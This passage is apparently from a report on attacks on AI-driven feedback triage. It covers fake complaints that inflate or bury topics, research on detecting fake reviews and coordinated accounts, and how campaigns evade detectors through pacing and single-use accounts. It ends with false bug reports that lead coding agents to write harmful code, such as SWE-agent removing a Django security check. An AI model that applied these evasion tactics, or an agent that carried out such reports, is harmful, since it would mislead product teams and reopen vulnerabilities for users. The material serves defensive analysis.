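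The experiment also doesn't show how many accounts an attacker would need, because the planted text went into existing reviews. The products had about 63 reviews each on average. An attacker posting from new accounts would have to add about 16 reviews to make up 20% of a typical product's total, and about 95 to make up 60%. They couldn't reach 100%, because the genuine reviews would still be there. The 20% and 60% results are therefore more relevant than the 100% result, but they are still only a rough guide, because the fake complaints would no longer appear inside real reviews that make them more credible.

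A single post may also count for more if its author claims to speak for many people. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) added misleading cues to the options models had to choose between. In a shopping task, cues about authority, marketing and popularity made the models significantly less reliable. In a task about academic papers, naming a prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by up to 32.5%, while changing the order or length of the options mostly had small effects. A user who claims that the whole forum has the same problem could plausibly mislead a triage agent similarly.

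Older recommender systems that predict a person's product ratings from review text were vulnerable too. *Shilling Black-box Review-based Recommender Systems through Fake Review Generation* (2023) trained a generator to write reviews that shift these predictions. On Yelp data, the version with all its training goals produced a shift of 0.228, compared with 0.029 for a baseline called Copycat, so the wording of the fakes mattered a lot. *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024) describes an attack closer to fake complaints from new accounts. The attack creates whole user profiles and uses a language model to write reviews that fit their fake ratings.

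None of these experiments tests whether a fake complaint leads to a ticket. Choosing the best air fryer is a different task from choosing the most urgent bug, and a triage agent may have error logs or usage data to consult. But an agent that only reads text to decide what users care about most would probably still respond to repetition, since the shopping models did even when warned. A pipeline like PostHog's is designed to give weight to repetition, though an invented bug would still have to pass the check against the code.

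### Burying a real complaint

Any ranking rule that lets fake complaints move one topic up also lets them push another down. If the team in the example only has time for its top three topics, 41 fake complaints about an invented topic are enough to push the genuine topic with 40 complaints into fourth place. The attacker doesn't have to mention the topic they want to hide, so anyone who investigates that topic will find nothing suspicious.

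Dilution works on rules that use shares or averages. The five genuine topics have 260 complaints in total, so the topic with 25 complaints makes up almost 10%. If the pipeline only opened tickets for topics with at least a 5% share, an attacker could push this one below the threshold by posting 241 complaints about other things. Under an average like ReFeed's, the attacker would post bland messages just similar enough to the proposal for the system to link them to it. If 40 real messages average 0.6 and the attacker adds 40 that score 0.2, the priority falls to 0.4, even though twice as many people seem to be discussing the subject.

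An attacker could keep a real problem from getting a ticket by making the system split the complaints about it into two groups. A topic with 25 complaints gets a ticket, but two groups of 13 and 12 don't. To cause a split, the attacker might post complaints that each combine half of the real problem with some other subject, hoping the system will sort the genuine posts into two groups. In AR-Miner, each sentence could be split between topics. If the topic model came to treat the 25 complaints as half about something else, their volume would drop to 12.5.

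This is harder than it sounds, because the decoys also count toward a group's total. Adding seven fakes to the group of 13 would bring it to 20, enough for a ticket, although the ticket might describe the wrong problem. The attacker would also have to predict how the system forms its groups, which is difficult without seeing them. Some splitting probably happens by accident, though. The overlapping stories in *From Reviews to Requirements* came from ordinary reviews, and a team that counts support for each story separately could underestimate a problem.

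Complaints about privacy and security are especially easy to bury because there are so few of them. Sorathiya and Ginde (2025), in *CMER*, used language models to search 382,432 one- and two-star reviews of investment apps for such complaints that an earlier keyword search had missed. They found 2,178, or about one review in 176. Their method judges each review separately, so a flood of posts about other things wouldn't change how it classifies any of them. A team could run a search like this alongside its ranking, so that a report of stolen money wouldn't have to outrank 120 requests for a dark mode to be noticed. But because the search covered only low-rated reviews, it would have missed a security problem reported in a four-star review.

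## How reliably can a single fake review be detected?

Neither people nor software can reliably identify a carefully written fake review from its text alone. Detectors do better when they can also use the history of the account that posted it, and the best result for an app store relies on such data. But all the published figures depend on how the researchers decided which reviews were fake, since they couldn't tell by reading them.

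### Wording, ratings and accounts

*Opinion spam* is fake reviews and comments meant to mislead readers or ranking systems. Much of the research on it concerns shops and hotels. *Opinion Spam and Analysis* (Jindal and Liu, 2008), an early attempt at detection, used 5.8 million Amazon reviews by 2.14 million reviewers.

Some review spam was easy to detect. Jindal and Liu hand-labeled 470 reviews that were really advertisements, questions or comments about a brand, and a classifier separated these from the rest with an AUC of 98.7%. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine review, so guessing scores 50%. Reviews that lied about a product were much harder to detect, and they couldn't reliably identify them even after reading a large number of reviews.

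Jindal and Liu used duplicate reviews as a substitute for confirmed spam. They counted two reviews as duplicates if they shared at least 90% of their two-word sequences. They treated duplicates as spam if they came from different accounts, or from one account reviewing different products. They ignored copies by one account on one product, because many of those came from people clicking the submit button twice. For manufactured goods, this gave them 4,488 spam reviews to compare with about 218,500 others.

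The classifier used 36 features. Some described the review, such as its length, its share of positive and negative words, how far its rating was from the product's average, and whether it was a bad review posted just after the product's first good one. Others described the reviewer's past ratings or the product's price and sales rank. The text features alone reached an AUC of 63%, the reviewer features 72.5%, and all 36 together 78%.

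About 95% of the duplicates came from accounts that had reused their own text on another product, so the classifier mostly learned to recognize people who do that. An attacker who words every complaint differently leaves no duplicates. Jindal and Liu argued that the classifier also worked on other spam, because it gave high scores to reviews by people who had rated several products of one brand well below average, placing 44% of these reviews in the most suspicious tenth. But a customer who had bought three bad products from the same company would also fit that description, and a feedback team would want to hear from them.

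### Why the same method scored 90% and 68%

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) avoided the labeling problem by commissioning fake reviews themselves. They paid 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to write a positive review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. The writers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a fake customer review. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, leaving out those by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake.

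Three students then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. They were right 62%, 57% and 53% of the time, and only the first did significantly better than chance. All three tended to judge reviews genuine, and one called fewer than 12% fake.

A classifier did far better, with an accuracy of 89.8% on hotels that weren't in its training data. It used single words, word pairs and counts of words in categories such as family or feelings. The genuine reviews contained more concrete detail about the place, with words like "bathroom", "small" and "location". The fakes had more superlatives and more mentions of the writer, their companions and the reason for the trip.

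This result didn't carry over to a real website. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tried the same method on Yelp reviews of Chicago hotels and restaurants. Yelp had filtered out about 14% of these reviews as suspicious, but the public could still read the filtered ones. Using only the words, the method was at most about 68% accurate on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews. It reached 89% when the researchers reran it on the paid-for hotel reviews, so the lower accuracy wasn't due to a mistake in copying the method. A classifier trained on the paid-for fakes was only 53% to 55% accurate when tested on Yelp's filtered reviews.

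The two studies used very different fakes. The paid writers probably knew little about the hotels and had no reason to try hard, and their word choice differed noticeably from that of real guests. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the difference in word use was 0.27 for the paid reviews and 0.12 for Yelp's hotel reviews. The writers whose reviews Yelp had filtered out mostly used the same words as everyone else and overused only a few, such as "us", "price" and "nice". An attacker who cares about the outcome and has used the product is probably closer to the Yelp writers.

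Mukherjee and colleagues got much better results from the reviewers' behavior. They measured the most reviews each person had posted in a day, the share of reviews that were positive, the average review length, how far the person's ratings were from other people's, and how much the person repeated themselves. Three quarters of the people with filtered reviews had posted six or more in one day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three. With these measures, accuracy rose to about 86%.

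This figure is hard to interpret because Yelp keeps its filter secret, and the researchers concluded that it probably uses reviewers' behavior too. If so, the 86% partly measures how well they copied the filter. Their data would also mislabel any fake that Yelp missed and any honest review that it wrongly removed. Yelp's filter was also much more likely to remove reviews by occasional, isolated users than by prolific, well-connected ones. A similar filter on a feedback pipeline would be more likely to remove reports from people who create an account just to report a fault.

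Ott and colleagues knew for certain which of their reviews were fake, but those fakes were unusually easy to spot. The reviews Yelp labeled as fake were more realistic, although nobody outside the company could check the labels.

### Fake reviews for sale in app stores

To get fake reviews that were realistic and reliably labeled, Martens and Maalej went to providers that trade in them. Of the 43 providers they found in 2017, 34 sold reviews and nine ran exchanges, where developers earn credits by reviewing each other's apps. A review cost $3.41 to $4.24 on average for an iPhone app and $1.73 to $2.14 for an Android app, depending partly on how many the customer bought. At the Android prices, the 20 fakes that would open a ticket in the earlier example would cost about $35 to $43. Getting 20 past a filter that catches 90% would take 200 fakes, which would cost about $350 to $430.

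The researchers posed as customers who wanted positive reviews of their own app and negative reviews of their competitors' apps. Eleven sellers replied, and six offered negative reviews. Seven of the eight who answered a question about wording were willing to post text supplied by the customer, so an attacker could have ordered a particular complaint. Half of those who answered a question about guarantees promised to replace any review that the store deleted.

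The exchanges had rules that made the trade harder to notice. Some told reviewers to keep the app installed for up to a week, and two required them to use it for several minutes before reviewing it. Another asked them to give some three- and four-star ratings, to wait between reviews, and to download other apps without reviewing them.

Martens and Maalej got nearly all of their 60,431 fake reviews from one exchange, which required a screenshot of every review as proof and left the screenshots where anyone could download them. They converted the images to text and looked for matches among 62.6 million reviews from Apple's US App Store. They found 8,607 that were still online, posted by 721 accounts. Apple may have removed some of the others, but some had probably appeared only in other countries' stores, and the researchers had also discarded reviews that were incomplete, duplicated or not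 in English.

The accounts behind the fakes looked quite different from ordinary ones:

| | Fake reviews | All reviews collected |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reviews per account | 29.9 | 2.5 |
| Accounts with only one review | 5.4% | 53.1% |
| Average time between an account's reviews | 79 days | 329 days |
| Reviews with five stars | 70% | 65% |
| Reviews with one star | 0.6% | 10% |
| Median length | 111 characters | 63 characters |

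Ordinary apps got the most reviews on the day of an update, while apps with fake reviews got the most on the eleventh day after it.

Martens and Maalej trained a classifier on 8,000 of the fakes and 8,000 random reviews from the store. They gave it 15 numbers about the account, the app and the review's length, and left out the wording, partly because of the poor results on Yelp. The best version was 97% accurate and used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Three of the numbers were almost enough by themselves: how many reviews the app had, how many the account had written, and how often the account posted.

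A feedback pipeline probably couldn't match this result. The classifier's most useful feature was the app's total review count, which is the same for every review of a company's own app and so can't separate the fakes from the rest. Support tickets and feedback forms also don't come with a public posting history. The test was probably too easy as well. Each fake account had written about 12 of the fake reviews on average, and the researchers split the reviews at random, so the same account could appear in both the training and test data with the same figures.

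The study also provides little evidence about fake complaints, since only about 50 of the 8,607 fake reviews had one star. An attacker could avoid the strongest warning signs by posting only one review from each account, as more than half of ordinary reviewers do, but would then need a new account for every complaint.

Fake praise can mislead a product team too. Martens and Maalej ran the 8,000 fake reviews through an existing tool for finding bug reports and feature requests, which found 362 bug reports and 521 feature requests. Some exchanges tell reviewers to mention features so that their praise sounds real, and people who have barely used an app may make up a request. The buyer might only want a better rating, but the requests could still end up in a competitor's market research.

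### Reviews written by language models

The sellers in 2017 said people wrote all their reviews. An attacker can now have a language model write them, which removes the cost of the writing but not the cost of the accounts.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, 288 British adults each judged 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 fakes written by OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers had studied how customers write and told the model to vary the length and include some spelling mistakes. The participants were right 50.8% of the time. They called 36% of the fakes fake, but also 34% of the real reviews, so a review they called fake was only slightly more likely to be fake than real. They were worst at recognizing fakes with low ratings, which most resemble complaints. The test included only 25 fakes, though, and most were positive.

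The researchers gave the same task to seven language models, including o1 itself. Their accuracy ranged from 36% to 50%, and together they caught only about 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 classified every review as real. The others seemed to rate longer, more detailed reviews as more likely to be real, and an attacker can easily add length and detail. These models date from early 2025. Newer ones might detect fakes better, but they probably also write better fakes. A triage agent shouldn't rely on a model's untested judgment of whether a complaint is fake.

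Software built to detect machine-written text can do better, but the results depend heavily on which model wrote the text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors against eleven ways of disguising text, including paraphrasing, swapping words and changing characters. For eight of the nine, the choice of model affected the results more than any disguise did. An attacker might therefore gain more by switching models than by disguising the text.

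Paraphrasing still helps the attacker somewhat. All nine detectors caught less machine-written text at a fixed cutoff after paraphrasing, although the AUC of five rose. AUC can rise while detection at one cutoff falls because it averages over every possible cutoff, and a working filter uses only one. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) found that Binoculars, otherwise a strong detector, lost the most accuracy under paraphrasing. Combining several detectors improved the results.

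Other work is more encouraging. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) describes a way to adjust a detector's scores that improved on the original detector in 91.4% of 888 tests involving different language models. It also helped in most tests with paraphrased text. The percentage doesn't measure how large the improvements were. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) presents a detector that its developers recommend for online reviews. They tested it on reviews by Gemini 2.0 Pro, a model not used in its training, and on academic writing in medicine, a subject that was also new to the detector.

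Complaints are also short, so a detector has little text to analyze. The median App Store review in Martens and Maalej's data was 12 words long.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text could not reliably identify fake reviews. Honest customers use language models to tidy or translate their complaints, and some complaints now come from customers' own agents, like the one that led to PostHog's fix in August. A filter that discarded machine-written text would have rejected that report, and it would still let through fake reviews written by hand.

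### When most of the reviews are genuine

Most of these studies used equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews. In a real feedback channel, the share of fakes before any filtering (the *base rate*) is probably small, so a much larger share of the reviews a detector flags would be genuine.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 reviews, of which 5% are fake. Its detector catches 90% of the fakes (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine reviews.

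| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Genuine | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 925 reviews, and only 450 of them are fake. Its precision is therefore about 49%. In general, with a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same detector's precision rises to 82% if a fifth of the reviews are fake, and falls to 15% if only one in a hundred is. In a week without any attack, it flags about 500 honest reviews out of 10,000, which a company could easily mistake for a small attack.

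For 90% precision at a 5% base rate, the detector could flag at most 50 of the 9,500 genuine reviews, or about one in 190. Martens and Maalej came close to this by retraining their classifier on mixtures with fewer and fewer fakes. The table shows the results for the random forest.

| Share of reviews that were fake | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 97% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |
| 5% | 88% | 90% |
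| 1% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 56% | 96% |

Precision stayed high because the retrained versions flagged far fewer genuine reviews, though they also missed more fakes. The false alarm rate implied by these results fell from about 2.6% with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews to 0.5% at a base rate of 5% and less than 0.1% at a base rate of 1%. A company that trained the classifier on equal numbers and used it unchanged would get a precision of about 66% at a base rate of 5% and 27% at 1%. To choose the right training mixture, the company would need to know its base rate, which an attacker can change from week to week.

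The classifier also gave inconsistent results on App Store reviews. When Martens and Maalej ran it on all 62.6 million, it flagged 35.5% of them. In the test with equal numbers, it had flagged less than 3% of a random sample of the same reviews. The researchers call the 35.5% a first indication and mention that fake reviews may be very common, but this can't explain why the sample and the whole store gave such different results. A company should therefore test a detector on its own feedback before using it to delete anything.

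### What false alarms cost

If the 475 false alarms were spread evenly, discarding them would barely affect a ranking. Every topic would lose 5% of its genuine complaints, so one with 120 would lose six. The damage would be greater for serious problems that few people report. In the investment app reviews that Sorathiya and Ginde searched, about one in 176 concerned privacy or security. At that rate, the 9,500 genuine reviews would include about 54 such reports, and the filter would discard two or three of them, one of which could be the only report of a particular flaw.

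False alarms probably aren't spread evenly across customers. A detector that looks for unusual accounts or ratings will more often wrongly flag unusual customers, such as someone who joins just to report a problem or who is much angrier than everyone else.

Having a person read only the text of the 925 flagged reviews wouldn't help much, since people are about as accurate as chance at identifying fake reviews from text alone. The reader would need other evidence, such as a purchase record or an error log.

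Jindal and Liu suggested giving suspicious reviews less weight instead of deleting them. In the example, a flagged review has a 51% chance of being genuine, so it could count as about half a complaint. But reducing the weight instead of deleting weakens the defense. If an attacker posts 50 fakes and the detector flags 45, deleting those leaves five, while giving them half weight leaves the equivalent of about 28, enough to open a ticket if the threshold is 20.

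An attacker could also make the filter remove a real complaint by making it look fake, most simply by copying it. Jindal and Liu proposed deleting all near-identical reviews of a product that come from different accounts, so one copy from a second account would remove the original too. Keeping the earliest version would prevent this if the filter had each review's posting time.

Fake ratings can also make an honest review look more suspicious if a detector treats distance from the average as a warning sign. Suppose an app has 40 reviews that average three stars. An honest one-star review is two stars below the average. If someone adds 120 five-star fakes, the average rises to 4.5, and the same review is now 3.5 stars below it.

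The attacker might even get honest customers to make their own complaints look fake. A complaint template shared on a forum as help would make their posts look like copies of each other, and a tool that rewrote their complaints could make them look machine-written. *Attacking Only Half the Data* applied its disguises to text written by people, and some detectors flagged up to 98% of it at a cutoff meant to flag only 1% of unaltered human writing. Nobody seems to have tried any of these tricks on a working feedback pipeline, but copying a complaint takes almost no effort, and the company might never notice that it had deleted a real one.

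## How reliably can a coordinated campaign be detected?

Software can catch most of the accounts in a campaign if they repeatedly copy each other's text, post within minutes of each other or post on the same targets. It is much worse at catching a small group of accounts that each post once, in different words and at different times. Such a group may be large enough to get a ticket opened.

### Why a group can give itself away

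Reviewers who seem genuine one at a time can look suspicious together. Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012) show this in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* with an example from Amazon. In December 2004, three accounts reviewed the same three products: two versions of a program for recording internet music, and an aquarium screensaver. The nine reviews had different wording, none looked deceptive, and five had only "helpful" votes. But all nine gave five stars and appeared within four days, and none of the accounts had reviewed anything else.

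Members of a campaign resemble each other because they share something hidden, such as an operator, an employer or a set of instructions. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, studied political *astroturfing*, in which participants in a coordinated campaign pose as ordinary people with independent opinions. They argue that organizers often hire workers who don't care about the cause and whose effort is hard to monitor. These workers save effort by copying text and posting from several accounts at once. The campaign accounts were also busiest during office hours, while ordinary users were more active in the evening.

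Sellers of fake reviews have a limited supply of reviewers, so the same people review unrelated products. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) found that Amazon products with bought reviews shared many more reviewers than other products did.

### Linking accounts step by step

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method that covers many earlier detectors. The method starts with a *trace*, a behavior that independent users would rarely share, such as posting the same sentence, choosing the same targets or being active in the same minutes. It lists each account's traces and calculates how similar each pair of accounts is. It then drops the weak links and looks for groups of accounts that are still connected.

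One common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two accounts share divided by the number that either of them has:

*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a company has a public board with 200 feature requests, and four accounts have each commented on five of them.

| Account | Requests it commented on |
|---|---|
| A | 3, 8, 14, 21, 30 |
| B | 3, 8, 14, 21, 42 |
| C | 3, 8, 14, 30, 42 |
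| D | 3, 17, 25, 33, 48 |

A and B have commented on six different requests between them and share four, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. A and C also score 0.67, as do B and C. D shares only request 3 with each of the others and scores 1/9, or 0.11. With a cutoff of 0.5, A, B and C form a group that excludes D.

Whether 0.67 is suspicious depends on how often it would happen by chance. Suppose request 3 is so popular that everyone comments on it, and people pick the other four at random. The chance that any two accounts match this closely is then about 1 in 81,000. But a thousand accounts make almost 500,000 pairs, so about six pairs would match by chance. The chance of finding any three accounts that all match each other is under 3%, so a group is better evidence than a pair.

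People's shared tastes produce more coincidences than random choice would, as when many people review an iPod, an iPhone and an iPad. Pacheco and colleagues therefore give popular items less weight in some of their tests, and in three of their five case studies they keep only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links. In the example, ignoring request 3 would cut D's similarity to the others to 0 and leave A, B and C at 0.6.

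They also exclude accounts with fewer than five to ten posts, depending on the trace. Without this minimum, two accounts that had each commented once, on the same request, would get a perfect score of 1, and so would every pair among 120 customers with the same complaint. This is a serious limitation for a feedback pipeline, because an attacker can use each account only once, as many honest reviewers do, and no account will have enough posts to compare.

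### How much of a campaign the detectors find

Mukherjee, Liu and Glance used human judges to decide which groups of reviewers were fake. They searched Amazon data for groups whose members had all reviewed at least three of the same products, and found 7,052. Eight employees of two shopping sites, Rediff and eBay India, then judged 2,431 of these groups. The judges agreed closely, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even though people are poor at judging single reviews. By the looser of two cutoffs, 38% of the groups were spam, so most groups that shared three products were probably innocent.

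The researchers' software, GSRank, scores each group on signs such as how close together its reviews were posted and how far its ratings are from everyone else's. It then adjusts the scores of groups, members and products based on one another, so that a group is rated more suspicious if its members also belong to other suspicious groups. Its AUC was 93% to 95%, compared with 62% to 74% for methods that used only the reviews' wording. These figures may overstate how well GSRank works, because the judges had received a list of warning signs that included reviews posted close together, which GSRank also uses.

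He, Hollenbeck and colleagues had more direct evidence, because they watched sellers ask for fake reviews in private Facebook groups. They identified about 1,500 of these sellers' products and compared them with 2,714 competing products. A classifier that used only the pattern of shared reviewers had an AUC of 89% and caught 80% of the products that had bought reviews. One that used only the reviews' wording caught 56%. The first classifier also flagged 16% of the competing products, though some of those may have bought reviews without the researchers noticing.

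The sellers bought only positive reviews. Sherry He and colleagues suggest that fake negative reviews cost more, because a seller would have to pay for a rival's product before someone could review it. This deterrent doesn't apply to free apps.

Schoch and colleagues tested their method on campaigns whose members Twitter had already identified. Their rule flags two accounts that post the same message within a minute of each other, or that retweet the same message within a minute of each other at least ten times. Across the campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, it caught 74% of the accounts on average. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's campaign aimed at the United States, it caught more than 80%, and it wrongly flagged about 1% of a comparison group of similarly active American users. At those rates, if one account in a hundred belonged to a campaign, only about 45% of the flagged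 accounts would be campaign accounts.

Twitter doesn't reveal how it identified the campaigns, and it may have used similar methods, which would make the test too easy. So Schoch and colleagues included a 2012 campaign by the South Korean secret service, for which the account names came from the agents' laptops.

If a feedback pipeline caught 74% of fake accounts, an attacker would need about 77 accounts to get 20 through. But the company wouldn't have to catch every account to stop the attack. If 15 of the 20 accounts behind a feature request turned out to be linked, someone could look more closely at the request before it's built.

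### Fake stars and accounts for sale on GitHub

Many of the issues that coding agents work on are on GitHub, where fake accounts are for sale. Users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and sellers offer stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched for fakes among 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

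Their tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project and does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project gets stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. StarScout found about six million suspected fake stars. The researchers then excluded projects where fakes made up only a small share of the stars, since fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. That left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

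Some researchers have bought bots on a black market to get accounts they knew were fake, according to *Attentional DoS* (2026). Hao He and colleagues didn't want to give the sellers money, so they tested their detector, StarScout, on a known malware campaign with 847 projects and 15,672 accounts. It found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts.

The researchers couldn't measure how many of the tool's alarms were right, so they checked what GitHub had deleted. It had removed 90% of the projects flagged as having fake star campaigns, compared with 5% of a random sample, and 57% of the flagged accounts, compared with 3.5%. This suggests that most of the flagged projects were abusive in some way, but GitHub may have deleted many of them for spreading malware rather than for fake stars. The flagged accounts that remain could be false alarms or fakes that GitHub missed.

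The accounts in these campaigns rarely opened issues or commented. The researchers consider these activities much harder to fake than a star, which was reasonable given that their data ended in 2024, but a language model can now write an issue in seconds. About 15% of the accounts already had a more realistic mix of activity, including code uploads.

StarScout would also miss a small campaign by accounts with ordinary histories. The researchers set their minimum at 50 stars because sellers rarely offer fewer, but in the earlier example 20 complaints were enough for a ticket.

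### When the group is real

Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group found on a single day had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president for its users after gun deaths. The accounts were acting together, but their owners may well have been real people who had signed up for the app.

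The researchers had no list of campaign members, so they inspected the flagged groups by hand. This can show how many groups were flagged correctly, but not how many campaigns the method missed. The researchers also warn that their method detects coordination but does not show whether it is malicious or even automated.

A strict test of wording and timing can distinguish some grassroots campaigns from astroturfing. Schoch and colleagues also examined *#allesindenArm*, a German campaign in which people encouraged each other to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its supporters posted the same message in the same minute about as rarely as random users did. The researchers expected this, because real supporters tend to pick up a message from one another over time and put it in their own words. A cruder test, such as checking for many complaints about one subject on one day, would flag the *Helldivers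 2* protest.

The choice of comparison users can make a detector look better than it is. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random users make the test too easy, and recommends comparing bots with innocent users who post as often. A company testing a detector on its own feedback should also include a week when a bad update made hundreds of honest customers complain at once.

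Attackers could exploit a company's response to an alarm. Sherry He and colleagues point out that if Amazon banned products for having fake reviews, sellers could buy fake reviews for their rivals to get them banned. An attacker could likewise discredit a genuine complaint by supporting it with obviously linked accounts. If 50 linked accounts repeat a problem that 40 customers have reported, the company should ignore the linked accounts and still count the 40 customers' reports.

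### Slow campaigns and old accounts

Posting slowly defeats detectors that rely on timing. GSRank's timing score falls to zero when a group spreads its reviews of a product over more than about 2.9 months. Schoch and colleagues used a one-minute window. They could widen it, but widening it a lot increased false alarms, and they consider anything under eight hours most reasonable.

An attacker can space posts so that no two fall within an eight-hour window and still get a ticket opened. In the earlier example, the pipeline needs 20 similar complaints in a week, which an attacker could reach by posting once every 8.4 hours. Posting much more slowly would miss the weekly count. Reusing the same accounts on several targets would still link those accounts, whatever the timing.

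Distrusting new accounts helps against throwaway accounts but not against those a seller has kept for years. On GitHub, the accounts that starred projects in lockstep had been active for about as long as those of ordinary users who give stars. Sherry He and colleagues also found signs that some experienced Amazon reviewers post many fake reviews. However, an old account used for many buyers is easier to link to others because it has more recorded activity.

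A stolen account is harder to detect, since its history belongs to an honest person and may have no connection to the rest of the campaign. A sudden change in the account's behavior may be a clue, and *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) investigates this kind of signal. But an honest customer may also start posting angrily after years of silence when an update deletes their files.

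### Accounts run by language models

Language models make it easy to vary the wording, timing and personality of each account. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied language, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. It predicts that swarms will get past detectors that rely on suspicious similarities between accounts.

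That is a forecast, and there is little evidence of swarms in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be widespread. It doesn't count a person who runs many accounts with AI help as a swarm. The distinction matters little for a feedback pipeline, because one person with a language model can easily produce 20 complaints that look unrelated.

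In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors find campaigns written by a language model. They added the campaigns to 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, so they knew exactly which messages were planted. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped its links or spread out its posts. A detector that compared the meaning of messages found loud campaigns, even when they were translated into another language, but missed quiet ones. It also wrongly flagged messages from some political perspectives more often than others.

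The researchers repeated the test on a simulated version of Telegram, where language models also wrote the ordinary posts, and every detector failed. The simulated ordinary posts were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out.

Coordinated campaigns may be hard to detect in a bug queue because honest customers who hit the same crash also send similar reports, which the pipeline is designed to group together. A detector that compares meaning would probably flag reports of a common fault as a campaign, at least without other evidence, but nobody seems to have tested one on product feedback.

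Many operators still don't disguise their coordination. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyzes 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that posted identical or nearly identical text. These accounts made 495 million coordinated posts between May 2024 and March 2026. The study was designed to find crude copying, so it can't show how many better-disguised campaigns there were.

AI agents can leave crude traces too. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for signs that one operator controlled several of them. It found at least one sign in 3,734 agents (13.7%). The signs included duplicate posts, numbered versions of the same name, and activity in the same ten-minute windows, measured by Jaccard similarity. Another sign was agents replying to their own posts, which is weak evidence of a shared operator, so 13.7% may be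 too high.

### What a platform can see and a company can't

A company that reads public posts usually sees a username, some text, a time and perhaps the account's earlier posts. The platform can also see the internet address and often the device behind each account, as well as any payments. If 20 differently worded complaints arrive hours apart from accounts with no shared history, the company has almost nothing to link them, but the platform might notice that they all came from the same phone. A careful attacker can also disguise an address or a device, though this adds to the cost of every account.

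Hao He and colleagues had years of public GitHub activity to analyze, but they say StarScout's evidence still isn't enough to justify punishing an account, and that GitHub would usually need private information such as internet addresses. Twitter has said that it used such information, along with tips from industry partners and law enforcement, in some of the takedowns that Schoch and colleagues studied.

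Platforms also see what an account does elsewhere. The method that caught 80% of the Amazon products with bought reviews depends on finding the same reviewers on different products, which a company can't do if it sees only the reviews of its own app. GitHub is a partial exception, because a public archive records much of what its users do. A company could use it to check whether the accounts supporting an issue have repeatedly acted together on other projects, though this would miss new or stolen accounts.

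The company can run much of this defense itself on feedback sent through its own support desk and forms. It can require people to log in, and it may know which accounts have paid, which devices they use and whether they have ever opened the feature they are complaining about. For app store reviews and posts on X, it mostly has to rely on the platform to catch fakes before its agent reads them.

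## Can a false bug report make a coding agent write harmful code?

In experiments, false bug reports have often made coding agents write harmful code. In three studies, researchers gave agents ordinary-looking bug reports that asked for something harmful. Success rates ranged from under 10% to 90%, depending on the agent and on how the researchers counted successes. All the experiments used copies of open-source projects, and no maintainer had to decide whether to release the resulting code.

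### The report as a specification

A coding agent relies on the ticket to determine what counts as a fix. If a ticket describes a function as wrongly rejecting some web pages, the agent tries to make the function accept them, and it may have little other information about how the function should behave. An attacker who files a false bug report therefore needs neither a crowd of other reporters nor hidden instructions, because the harmful change is the task the agent is given.

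Agents also tend to change the code that a report points to. *PatchBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair security flaws, found that 81% of the patches by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function in the crash trace, the list of functions running when the program failed. In one case, the agent only added a check where the program crashed, while the developers had fixed the cause in the compiler. Those traces were genuine, and the crash site is often a sensible place to look, but an attacker who makes up the evidence could probably steer an agent the same way.

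In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito trace one false report about Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a function that strips HTML tags from text, and a security fix had made it reject some input with very long unclosed tags. The report contained a complaint that the fix was breaking legitimate pages and a request to restore the old behavior. SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, removed the check, which brought back the vulnerability.

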